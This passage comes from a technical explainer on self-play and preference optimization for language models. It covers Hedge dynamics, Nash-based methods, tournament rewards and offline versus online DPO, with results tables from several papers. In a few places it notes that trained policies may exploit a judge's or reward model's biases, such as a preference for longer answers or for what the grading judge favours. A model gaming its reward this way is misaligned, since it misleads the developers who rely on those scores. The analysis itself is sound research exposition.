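Suppose both learners start from the same policy and use the same update rule, sharing random numbers if the rule makes random choices. In the first round, each learner receives feedback on how well every response does against the other's policy. The two policies are identical, so by antisymmetry the feedback is identical too, and the rule produces the same new policy for both. The same happens in every later round, so the second learner is always an exact copy of the first, and a developer can delete it. The argument fails for a judge that favors whichever response comes first, because such a judge isn't antisymmetric.

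The update rule also has to be "no-regret". A learner's regret after T rounds, R(T), is the payoff that the best single response would have earned over those rounds, minus the payoff the learner did earn. Under a no-regret rule, R(T)/T shrinks toward zero. In self-play the policy earns exactly 0 in every round, because it plays against its own copy. Its regret is therefore just what the best fixed response would have earned against the successive policies p₁ to p_T:

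$$\frac{R(T)}{T}=\max_y\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}s(y,p_t)=\max_y\, s(y,\bar p)$$

Here p̄ is the average of the T policies, and the right side is the highest score any other policy can get against it. As this score goes to zero, p̄ approaches a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

The speed of convergence depends on the update rule. Hedge, a standard no-regret rule, multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηs), where s is its payoff against the current policy and η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. For a prompt with |A| possible responses, Swamy and colleagues prove that the average policy after T rounds is within 8√(log|A|/T) of a minimax winner. With three responses and 10,000 rounds, no rival wins more than about 52.1% of comparisons against the average policy. Halving this bound on the error takes four times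 as many rounds.

When one response is the best, the error can fall roughly in proportion to 1/T, so halving it takes only about twice as many rounds. However, the proof requires the best policy to beat every other by more than some margin Δ, and the payoff between any two of the others to be no more than Δ. The 51/49 example from the last section doesn't meet these conditions, because A beats both alternatives with a payoff of only 0.02, while B's payoff against C is 1. The faster bound also grows in proportion to the number of policies, so it is of no practical use for a language model. The slower bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses.

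### Win rates as rewards

In the version of SPO for prompts, the policy writes k responses to each one, the judge compares every pair, and each response's share of wins is its reward. Suppose a judge compares four responses, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Against 4 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample 1 | – | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Sample 2 | 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
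| Sample 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.33 |
| Sample 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.33 |

PPO or a similar algorithm then makes samples 1 and 2 more likely and samples 3 and 4 less likely. Samples 1, 2 and 4 form a cycle, so no set of scores could fit all the results, but every sample still has a win rate.

These rewards always average one half, however good or bad the samples are, because every comparison has one winner. A developer therefore can't tell from the reward curve whether training is working. If the policy later generates only answers that beat sample 1, the reward of sample 1 falls to 0.

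Control tasks, such as making a simulated robot walk, have no prompt, so any two attempts can be compared. For these tasks, SPO keeps a queue of recent attempts, usually 10 to 100, and rewards each new attempt by its win rate against the queue. It divides this reward equally among the attempt's steps. This made learning faster and doesn't change which policy is best. SPO returns the policy that did best on validation data, although the theorem is about the average policy.

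Human judges can't answer after every step, but Swamy and colleagues show that the policy can stay fixed while a batch of comparisons accumulates, as long as the batch size grows more slowly than the square root of the number of rounds.

### Tests on simulated control tasks

Swamy and colleagues compared SPO with a reward-model baseline over 10 random seeds per task. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and the same policy and critic networks, and differed only in how they turned comparisons into rewards. They kept updating the reward model with new comparisons throughout training, which made the baseline much stronger than two-stage RLHF. The baseline did worse when they froze the reward model partway through.

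The first tests used cyclic preferences among three options, with three groups of people, each of which cared about only one pair. SPO's average choices over 50 million steps matched the minimax winner almost exactly. Training with a reward model nearly always produced a policy that picked a single option. A reward model that tracks the current policy closely enough behaves like SPO, so updating it more often might have helped in theory, but in practice this made training unstable.

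A second cyclic test used a simulated four-legged robot, the MuJoCo "ant", on a flat plane. The preference function favored distance from the center up to a radius of 10, and made each attempt lose to attempts that ended a little further around the circle. During training, the robot's final position swept around a circle of about that radius. Averaged over training, these positions resemble the minimax winner, but at any one time the policy was heading for a particular part of the circle.

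When the preferences always favored the attempt with the higher true reward, SPO matched or beat the reward model. This is the easiest case for a reward model, because a correct reward exists. SPO also needed fewer comparisons, about 1 million versus about 2.5 million for the reward model, though the researchers hadn't tuned either method to use fewer.

Noise reversed the result on some tasks. With a fraction of the judgments flipped at random, SPO did about as well as the reward model in some environments and noticeably worse in others. A reward model averages over the noise in thousands of comparisons, while SPO uses only the comparisons for the current attempt. The queue in these tests held 100 attempts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With four samples per prompt, each response has only three comparisons, and the standard error would be about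 29 points. Noise could therefore be a bigger problem for language models than it was here.

In the last test, preferences depended on the history of an attempt. The robot had to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its reward in the final quarter below a limit. A policy that stays below the limit in every quarter earns at most four times the limit. SPO consistently exceeded that total by moving fast early and slowing down at the end, while policies trained with the reward model often didn't. However, this reward model scored each moment separately, so it couldn't represent a rule about the final quarter. Reward models in RLHF score the whole response, so this advantage of SPO may not carry over to RLHF.

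The paper has no language-model experiments. It also assumes that preference queries are easy to obtain, as they are in a simulator, which can answer a million of them with very little compute. Swamy and colleagues suggest fitting a preference model when only a fixed dataset is available, but they didn't test this.

### Why the latest policy can circle

When preferences form a cycle, the average policy and the latest policy can behave very differently. In rock-paper-scissors, the minimax winner plays each move a third of the time. The table shows Hedge starting from 50% rock with η = 1. The last column counts a tie as half a win.

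| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 62% |
| 4 | 21% | 61% | 18% | 70% |
| 9 | 14% | 10% | 76% | 83% |
| 14 | 87% | 7% | 7% | 90% |
| Average of rounds 0 to 13 | 33% | 29% | 38% | 54% |

Rock is common at first, so paper does well and becomes common. That favors scissors, which brings back rock. Each swing is larger than the last, so the latest policy becomes easier to beat, even as the average policy becomes harder to beat. A smaller step size slows the growth of the swings but doesn't stop it.

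The average improves because Hedge keeps a running total. After T rounds, the logarithm of a response's weight w (its probability before rescaling) has changed by η times the sum of its payoffs, and so

$$s(y,\bar p)=\frac{\log w_T(y)-\log w_0(y)}{\eta\,T}$$

In the example, rock's log-weight rises by 1.26 over 14 rounds, or 0.09 per round, so its payoff against the average policy is only 0.09. As long as the log-weights grow more slowly than the number of rounds T, every response's payoff against the average policy falls to zero or below.

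For a language model, the average policy is hard to use. Averaging the weights of the checkpoints doesn't average their outputs, so a developer would have to keep every checkpoint and choose one at random for each response. A hundred checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 1.4 TB at 2 bytes per weight. This is why later work on language models has tried to make the final policy converge.

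### Self-play on language models

For a prompt x, Hedge's update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta\, s(y,\pi_t)}$$

This is the formula for the best policy in KL-regularized RLHF, with the latest policy as the reference, the payoff as the reward, and 1/η in place of β. There are too many possible responses to rescale each one's probability individually, so the methods for language models repeatedly train the policy to approximate this kind of update.

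Nash-MD, from the original NLHF paper, changes the opponent to a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The mixture gives each response a probability proportional to the product of its probabilities under the two policies, each raised to a power. The final policy converges quickly to the equilibrium of the KL-penalized game. The paper's language experiments were on summarization.

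SPPO (2024) shares its full name, Self-Play Preference Optimization, with SPO. It estimates each response's win rate from samples and changes the response's probability accordingly. Its convergence guarantee covers only the average policy. Direct Nash Optimization (2024) applies DPO repeatedly to new samples. Iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO, 2024) uses a squared loss on pairs of responses. Comparing the log-ratios of two responses cancels the rescaling factor, as in DPO, so INPO doesn't have to estimate each response's win rate.

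*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared INPO with XPO, a version of DPO that assumes a reward and adds a term to encourage exploration. Both methods trained online, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and generating new responses to 20,000 prompts in each of three rounds. The table gives win rates averaged over three training runs and includes DENPO, the paper's own method.

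| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (GPT-4o mini as judge) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 45.3% |
| INPO | 53.7% | 50.8% |
| INPO, η eight times as large | 30.2% | 17.7% |
| DENPO, η eight times as large | 58.3% | 55.1% |

INPO beat XPO by five to seven points, but probably not because it can handle preferences that no reward can rank, such as cycles. The training feedback came from a reward model, so it contained no cycles. XPO also drew half its responses from the reference policy, unlike INPO. The lead shows that a self-play update can work well on a language model even when a reward exists.

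Nan and colleagues developed DENPO because INPO learns only from responses that its policy already tends to write. DENPO adds a term that keeps each new policy close to the last, and an adversary that looks for poorly explored responses. They prove that INPO can need a number of samples that grows exponentially in 1/β. In their worst case, with β = 0.01, a developer could collect nine billion samples and still have at least an even chance of making no real progress. But their experiments used a β of 0.0025, for which the bound is far larger, and INPO improved substantially within three rounds. Good responses were evidently much easier to find than in the worst case. The largest gain in the table comes from the best of four settings that they tried for DENPO.

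### Getting the final policy to converge

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference policy can turn the outward spiral into an inward one, but it also moves the equilibrium. Suppose the reference policy in rock-paper-scissors plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. With β = 1, the policy settles at 46% rock, 32% paper and 22% scissors, and a rival who always plays paper wins 62% of the time. With β = 0.1, the same rival wins only 51% of the time. A weaker penalty also damps the swings less, so training has to take smaller steps.

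Optimistic methods can converge without this bias. They take a trial step using the previous round's feedback, find out what does well against the trial policy, and then take the real step from the original position. This corrects for the opponent's next update, since the opponent is a copy of the model and changes with it. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares several algorithms by the number of rounds they need to reach a gap of δ. A gap of 0.02 means that no rival wins more than 51% of comparisons.

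| Algorithm | Rounds needed, up to logarithmic factors | Guarantee covers the final policy | Needs only simple gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO (2024) | 1/δ² | no | no |
| MPO (2024) | 1/δ² | yes | no |
| ONPO (2025) | 1/δ | no | no |
| EGPO (2025) | 1/δ | yes | yes |
| OMWU | log(1/δ) | yes | yes |

Reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 times as many rounds at the rate 1/δ² and ten times as many at 1/δ. After an initial period of oscillation, OMWU, the optimistic version of Hedge, needs only a fixed number of extra rounds for each tenfold reduction.

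Chen and colleagues' result for OMWU assumes that some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. This holds in rock-paper-scissors, but it fails whenever one response loses to all the others, as gibberish normally would, or when there is a Condorcet winner and no ties. The assumption is therefore unrealistic for most prompts. Chen and colleagues also cite a proof that algorithms of this kind can converge arbitrarily slowly, even in games with two actions.

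Chen and colleagues ran their experiments on artificial games with 10 or 100 responses. OMWU did best, and the regularized methods stopped at a gap that depended on β. SPPO, MPO and ONPO didn't converge, despite a long search for good settings. These three methods solve a small training problem in every round, and the researchers limited each one to ten gradient steps. More steps might have helped, but the methods were already taking 3 to 10 times as long as the others. The researchers didn't have the computing resources to test OMWU on a language model.

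Another option is to solve the game after training. In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026), the model writes N responses to a prompt, a preference model compares all the pairs, and an algorithm finds the equilibrium among the responses. The method then draws its answer at random from that equilibrium. Averaging is easy here because the policy is only a list of N probabilities, so the self-play version of the method returns the average over all rounds. On a summarization dataset, the method matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model without changing any weights.

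The method needs many comparisons for every prompt. Hosseini and colleagues prove that its error grows with the preference model's error and with how poorly the original model covers the possible responses. If a prompt had ten equally likely answers and the preference model had a typical error of 0.01, the theorem would require 212 samples, or more than 22,000 pairs. Real text has an enormous number of unlikely responses, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful, so the support for the method comes from its experiments.

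### Tournament rewards

In 2026, relative win rates became popular as rewards for a different reason. Developers wanted to use reinforcement learning on tasks like travel planning and research reports, where no program can check the answer. A language model can score each response, but the scores are noisy. In *ArenaRL*, published in January, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that as the policy improves, its responses become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. Repeated scores of the same response varied about as much as scores of different responses. GRPO then magnifies the noise because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation, which is small when the scores are close together.

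ArenaRL replaces the scores with a ranking from a seeded knockout. It first compares every response with an anchor, which is a response the model generated without random sampling. It then uses the results to seed a bracket and ranks the responses by how far they get. For eight responses, this takes 14 comparisons, while comparing all pairs takes 28. In a test on travel planning, the knockout reached an average win rate of 32.5%, almost the same as the 32.9% for comparing all pairs. Comparing each response only with the anchor took fewer comparisons but reached only 27.8%.

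In the main experiments, GRPO and ArenaRL both started from a model that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, then trained on fresh samples:

| Method | Travel planning | Research reports | Reports with a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16.4% | 16.7% | 32% |
| GRPO | 16.4% | 25.2% | 17% |
| ArenaRL | 41.8% | 64.3% | 99% |

The middle columns show win rates against a fixed set of answers from strong commercial models. For research reports, they count only valid answers, so GRPO's 25.2% is based on 17 reports. The gaps are large, but ArenaRL differed from GRPO in both its use of a tournament and the information given to its judge. ArenaRL's judge saw the whole process, including the reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge saw only the final answer. Seeing where an agent went wrong may help a judge give better feedback even without comparing responses, so the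 results don't show how much the tournament contributed.

Rankings also don't remove noise when responses are equally good. Ranking eight equally good responses still gives one a reward of 1 and another a reward of 0.

*Tournament-GRPO*, from May 2026, makes a cleaner comparison. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, used the same judge, the same number of samples and the same written criteria for every method. Their tournaments put eight responses into random groups, let the winners advance, repeat the whole process several times and add up the points. One baseline uses each response's win rate against the other seven, which is exactly SPO's reward. The scores are from Deep Research Bench after two passes through the training data:

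| Reward for each response | Overall score |
|---|---|
| One score from the judge, with GRPO | 32.1 |
| Separate scores for each criterion, with GRPO | 41.2 |
| Separate scores, each normalized on its own (GDPO) | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 50.6 |
| Best tournament | 55.1 |

Win rates did far better than ordinary scores, but GDPO did equally well without comparisons. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from a better-scaled signal, which careful normalization can also provide.

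The best tournament's lead of 4.4 points over GDPO is less secure. Yang and colleagues tried ten tournament designs, which averaged 51.8, and four of them scored below the all-pairs baseline. Each result comes from a single run. After the first pass, raising the number of repeats from three to four lowered the score from 52.3 to 46.3, which is hard to explain except by variation between runs. The judge that supplied the rewards also graded the final reports, so the policy may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly.

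Both methods use comparisons to get a less noisy signal and then train as if it were an ordinary reward. Neither is designed to find an equilibrium. Comparing all pairs happens to give SPO's reward, but a knockout doesn't. In the table of four samples above, sample 1 wins the knockout if it meets sample 2 in the first round, but loses that round if it meets sample 4. When preferences form a cycle, the reward from a single knockout therefore depends on how the samples are paired. Repeating the tournament with random groups, as Tournament-GRPO does, averages out some of this dependence.

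### The cost and bias of the judge

The number of comparisons grows quickly when every pair is compared, from 28 for 8 samples to 120 for 16. In Yang and colleagues' first pass, training took about 11 hours with separate scores, 68 hours with three repeats of the tournament and 89 hours with all pairs. The number of calls doesn't fully explain these differences, because a single tournament needs seven calls, one fewer than separate scoring, yet training with it took 60 hours. For each comparison, the judge has to read at least two long reports, and later rounds of a tournament have to wait for earlier ones.

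ArenaRL also judges every pair in both orders to cancel position bias, which doubles the number of judge calls. Swapping the order can't remove a bias toward longer answers, because that bias is present in either order. The minimax winner is especially sensitive to such a bias. If a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 52% of the time, the longest answer beats all the others, and without a KL penalty the minimax winner gives that answer every time.

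Random errors can have the same effect. Distinguishing a 51% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence takes about 10,000 comparisons of the same two responses, far more than any developer collects. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the opponent choose a rival policy and also change the preference probabilities, within a set distance of their estimates. In small artificial games, the resulting policy had a better worst case than Nash-MD's on every prompt. In summarization, outside language-model judges preferred its output in five of six configurations. Someone still has to decide how wrong the preference model might be, and the convergence guarantee again covers only the average policy.

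## Fixed datasets versus fresh samples

The self-play methods in the last section generate new responses throughout training, while DPO normally learns from a fixed dataset. Because DPO is usually offline and PPO is online, comparisons between them often confound the choice of loss with the source of the responses.

### Offline, online, iterative and on-policy

In offline training, the developer uses a fixed set of responses collected before the first update, while in online training the current policy writes new responses before every update. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe the range between them with a number, s, which is how many updates the policy takes before the developer refreshes the copy of it that generates responses. Online training has s = 1, offline training has s = ∞, and semi-online training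 is anything in between. Iterative training is semi-online training with a large s, in which the policy trains on a whole dataset, writes a new one and starts again.

*Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines on-policy learning as learning from responses that the current model generated. Off-policy learning uses responses from any other source, such as humans or an earlier policy. A dataset sampled from the starting model is therefore on-policy for the first update and becomes increasingly off-policy as the model changes, although training on it is offline throughout. Online training can be partly off-policy, as with XPO, which takes half its responses from the reference policy.

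DPO's loss can be computed from any two responses to a prompt and a label for which one is preferred, regardless of who wrote the responses or when. To run DPO online, a developer has the current policy write several responses to a prompt, scores them with a reward model, and pairs the best with the worst. A reward model can also label a fixed dataset once, before training starts. PPO is less flexible because its updates are designed for responses from the current policy or a very recent one.

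Generating and labeling new pairs gives up much of what made DPO cheap, although online DPO still needs no critic.

### What a fixed dataset leaves open

Misspecification can make DPO and two-stage RLHF produce different policies even with unlimited data. Coverage is a separate problem that depends on which responses the data contain. In an earlier example, the dataset compared only A with B, which left the probability of C undetermined. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this problem remains even if DPO's implicit rewards are almost exactly right for every response in the data.

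Suppose the reference policy gives responses 1 and 2 a probability of 50% each and never writes response 3. People like 1 and 2 equally, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. Let β be 0.1, and suppose that DPO's implicit reward is too low by just 0.01 for both responses. Each then has a probability of

$$0.5\times e^{-0.01/0.1}\approx 45.2\%$$

and the remaining 9.5% goes to response 3, which might be gibberish. With an error of 0.05, response 3 would get 39%. The DPO loss can't detect this, because the difference between the two implicit rewards is still exactly right.

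Reinforcement learning does detect it, because a policy that sometimes writes response 3 will sample that response during training. The reference policy never writes response 3, so the KL penalty on that sample is infinite and outweighs any finite score from the reward model. Both methods start from the same KL-penalized objective, but only reinforcement learning measures the penalty on the policy's own responses.

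To state this generally, Song and colleagues define coverage by the largest ratio between a policy's probabilities and those of the reference policy, which they assume generated the data:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C$$

Global coverage requires this bound for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. If ε is the mean squared error of the learned reward on the reference policy's responses, DPO and RLHF both come within a constant times C√ε of the best policy's value. DPO needs the global C for this guarantee, and without global coverage its policy can be arbitrarily bad. RLHF needs only the local C, which is never larger than the global one.

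The guarantee for RLHF assumes that the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, which developers can enforce by clipping them. The policy's KL divergence from the reference is then at most 2R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20 nats, and a policy within 20 nats of the reference can put all its probability on a response that the reference produces about once in 485 million samples. The local C can therefore be very large too. The theorem shows a real difference between the methods, but at common settings it doesn't guarantee that RLHF will do well.

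Song and colleagues also tested the idea with a method they call hybrid preference optimization (HyPO). It trains on fixed preference pairs with the DPO loss and samples new responses from the policy to measure and penalize the KL divergence. Nobody labels the new responses, so HyPO needs no reward model. On summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate from DPO's 44.4% to 50.5% and cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 nats. With 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate rose from 42.2% to 46.4%. These results suggest that fresh samples help even when they are unlabeled. HyPO still had a lower win rate than published PPO results for the same task, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that coverage may not be the whole explanation.

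Giving more probability to unseen responses can also be correct. Suppose responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the reference policy gives them equal probability, and β is 1. The data compare only responses 1 and 2, but the network represents response 2 as halfway between the other two. When the policy learns that response 2 is better than response 1, it also learns that response 3 is better than response 2, and the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the data have become less likely, which is one harmless reason why the probability of chosen responses can fall during DPO training.

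This kind of extrapolation depends on whether the responses share features. In a simulation by Song and colleagues with 100 responses described by 16 shared features, both DPO and reinforcement learning made the best response more likely, even though it wasn't in the data. When they used 500 responses that shared no features, DPO still shifted probability to unseen responses, but without any information about which of them were good.

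### How one batch can improve the next

Coverage can also change during training. Suppose the starting policy writes the best answer to a prompt once in 1,000 tries. Only about one pair in 500 includes that answer, so nearly all the labels compare worse ones. If a first round of training raises the best answer's probability to 10%, about one pair in five includes it, and the policy learns much more from the same number of labels in the second round.

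Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, turn this into a theorem. In each round of their algorithm, the current policy writes a batch of pairs, people or a judge label them, and ordinary DPO fits a new policy to that batch. Let C measure how poorly the starting policy covers the target, let R bound the distance between their parameters, and let ε be the error one is willing to accept in the parameters. Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the number of labeled pairs needed is

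$$\text{offline: at least }\frac{C}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad \text{on-policy: }\max\left(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

If C is a million, R is 14 and ε is 0.01, an offline learner needs 10 billion pairs and on-policy DPO needs about 7 million. The separation is exponential in the sense that the offline requirement multiplies C by 1/ε², while the on-policy requirement multiplies it only by a logarithm. The offline figure is a worst-case bound that applies to every method that learns from the starting policy's samples, including fitting a reward model to them.

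On-policy training still needs a decent starting policy. Both kinds of learner need about C pairs before they can make progress, and C can grow exponentially with R. The proof also assumes that Bradley–Terry holds, that a response's log-probability changes linearly with a fixed set of features, and that the policy class contains the target. The proof leaves out constants that are large and grow with the number of features.

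In practice, the most important assumption is that every new label reflects people's true preferences. Developers usually label new responses with a reward model, and Kim, Yun and colleagues note that the policy then converges to whatever that model rates highly. If they trained the reward model on the same fixed dataset that offline DPO uses, online training adds no human information, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to outperform offline DPO.

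### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

Online training outperformed offline training in experiments at Google DeepMind. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used the IPO loss for both, so that only the source of the responses differed. Offline runs used the responses in the dataset. In online runs, the current policy generated the responses, and a preference model trained on that same dataset selected the winners. The researchers then used a separate "golden" preference model to evaluate the finished policies, comparing those with equal KL divergence from the fine-tuned model.

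Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, with the largest leads in summarization and helpfulness. The researchers pooled offline results over many settings and barely tuned the online runs, which favored offline training in that respect. Both kinds of policy eventually got worse as they moved further from the starting model.

Tang and colleagues then tested possible explanations for the gap. Differences in the variety or quality of responses didn't convincingly explain it, and larger policies didn't close it. Offline policies were better at predicting which of two given responses people would prefer, but they wrote worse responses. Offline training did improve when its data resembled the starting policy's own output. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' theory, in which coverage depends on which responses the policy is likely to produce, not on variety for its own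 sake.

Also in 2024, Tajwar and colleagues studied on-policy sampling together with contrastive losses, which raise the probability of one response relative to another, as DPO's loss does. According to Song and colleagues, Tajwar's group concluded that the two have separate benefits and work best together. However, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, list that work among studies whose preference model had learned from a lot of outside data. One would expect online training to do better in such a setup, since it has more information.

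Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta varied s directly. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems, where a program checked the answers, and on real users' chat prompts, where an off-the-shelf reward model scored the responses. The offline runs also used the starting model's responses, labeled by the same program or reward model, so the comparison isolates the effect of freshness especially well. GPT-4o judged the responses on the chat benchmarks.

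| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's improvement in math, but only a quarter of it on AlpacaEval. Semi-online training has the advantage that the policy can generate all the responses for the next s updates in parallel. In math, it did about as well as online training even at s = 100, when responses were up to 100 updates old. In chat, s = 100 was too unstable to use.

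Some of the online advantage in chat may come from having more data. The researchers trained on 1,000 chat prompts for 1,500 updates, or about 47 passes. An offline run therefore trains on the same responses dozens of times, while an online run generates new ones on every pass.

The experiments of Kim, Yun and colleagues fit this explanation. On summarization, they compared five rounds of on-policy DPO with five passes of offline DPO over the first round's data. The offline policy stopped improving after the first pass and then got worse, while the on-policy one made large gains. In general chat, the starting model had a length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 32.0%. Three rounds of on-policy DPO raised it to 39.8%, 43.2% and then 45.4%. Three passes of offline DPO reached 41.3%, more than one round of fresh samples but less than two.

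Zhang, Zhou and Cai suggest that part of the gap comes from where the labels come from. They trained small models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and also found that iterative DPO, using an explicit preference model trained on the same comparisons, beat offline DPO. But when they used that model's estimated probabilities as labels for the original pairs, offline training performed comparably to iterative DPO and took about 42% less time. Online training also did better in the controlled summarization experiments in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, without new human data.

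### Two results in favor of offline training

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found the opposite pattern when they trained models in several European languages. Their model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and a reward model trained only on English preferences scored them. They paired the best response with one that scored about two standard deviations below average, then ran offline DPO. On Danish tasks, this improved a 9-billion-parameter model by about 0.6 points. Online DPO with the same reward model kept the score within 0.2 points of its starting value and was more erratic.

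Zhang, Basirat and Elliott blame a feedback loop. In online training the policy keeps adapting to the reward model's errors, whereas a fixed dataset contains only the errors it made on the original responses. This is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. To save computation, they generated 16 responses per prompt in the online run instead of 64. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 is about 2.3 standard deviations above average and the best of 16 only about 1.8, so the online run had worse examples to learn from. The online run also covered only one model and one language, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

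They also trained the model on responses from a different, smaller model with 3 billion parameters, and concluded that on-policy data are essential. But the difference was small. Averaged over seven languages, multilingual training improved scores by about 0.4 points with the model's own responses and 0.2 with the other model's. In Danish, the other model's responses worked better. The smaller model's responses may also be of lower quality, so the test can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of which model wrote the responses.

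In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue for offline training on the basis of cost. OffSeeker is a research agent with 8 billion parameters that searches the web over many steps. The team first trained it to imitate 33,000 successful searches by stronger models. OffSeeker then attempted new tasks, a language model scored the attempts, and the team trained the agent with offline DPO on about 21,000 pairs of better and worse attempts. In a separate trial, 50 updates of GRPO cost about $350 in search fees, and each update took 20 to 30 minutes.

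OffSeeker scored 26.6% on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese web-search benchmark, slightly above the 25.5% of WebSailor-32B, a larger agent that had gone through online training. This shows that a cheap offline pipeline can produce a competitive agent. It doesn't show what online training would have added, because the two agents also differ in their base models and data. A more useful comparison is how much the last stage of training improved each agent over its own fine-tuned version. Zhou and colleagues' results include the following scores:

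| Agent | Last stage | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B | offline DPO | 47.6% → 51.5% | 24.2% → 26.6% |
| DeepDive-9B | online RL | – | 15.7% → 15.1% |
| WebSailor-v2-30B | online RL | 66.0% → 74.1% | 28.3% → 44.1% |

OffSeeker had most of its ability before DPO. Online reinforcement learning did not improve DeepDive's score on this benchmark but raised WebSailor-v2's by almost 16 points, so it can sometimes add far more than OffSeeker's offline DPO stage did.

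### What might explain the disagreement

The accuracy with which the reward model scores the policy's later outputs probably matters more to the CROCO result than whether the reward model is external to the policy. An external reward model can't explain the result by itself, because Lanchantin and colleagues and Kim, Yun and colleagues also used off-the-shelf reward models for chat, and online DPO performed better in both cases. The CROCO reward model chose the better response 88.2% of the time on a benchmark covering 23 languages, but the benchmark uses fixed pairs, and a policy in online training can drift toward responses that the reward model scores less reliably.

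However, accurate labels don't guarantee a bigger advantage for online training. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, fresh samples helped more in chat than in math, even though the program that checked math answers was more trustworthy than any reward model. They acknowledge that the chat policy may have exploited the reward model's preference for long answers, although they chose checkpoints by length-adjusted scores and used benchmarks that control for length.

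The freshness of the offline data explains more. CROCO and OffSeeker both built their preference pairs from the model they were about to train, so the data were on-policy at the start. CROCO also made only one pass through its data, about 310 updates per language (20,000 prompts in batches of 64), and LoRA limits how much the model can change. The data therefore had little time to become stale. In the summarization experiment of Kim, Yun and colleagues, the offline policy deteriorated only after the first pass. Fresh data would explain why online DPO gained no advantage in Danish, but not why it did half a point worse. The smaller number of samples and ordinary variation between runs could account for that difference.

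Lanchantin and colleagues' offline data also came from the starting model, and offline DPO still did clearly worse. Starting with fresh data is therefore not enough for a long training run. A developer planning one short pass can reasonably sample and label the data in advance. A longer run needs new samples from time to time, though perhaps not at every update.

The task also limits how much either method can gain. The Danish benchmark tests things like reading comprehension, general knowledge and grammar, which preference training hardly changes. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares whole answers, online DPO gained 31 points. For web agents, the choice between them may depend on how much work each sample takes, since a single attempt can involve a dozen searches. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest semi-online training for agents, because the policy can keep updating while slow attempts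 finish, but they tested it only on math and chat.

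## Why a reward model can help although it adds no information

Online training needs labels for its fresh samples. In some of the last section's experiments, those labels came from a reward model trained on the same comparisons as offline DPO, and online training still did better. Swamy and colleagues try to explain why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

The dataset contains about 92,900 human comparisons of summaries, and each comparison carries at most one bit of information about what people prefer. A reward model fitted to these comparisons can't add to that information, however many new summaries it scores. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory by which processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. Fitting a reward model first also gives no advantage if the model classes match and optimization is exact, by the equivalence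 theorem in the same paper.

### Two ways to use the same comparisons

Swamy and colleagues trained three open language models from the Pythia family, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned each model on 117,000 example summaries, then used the fine-tuned model as the starting point for both the policy and the reward model.

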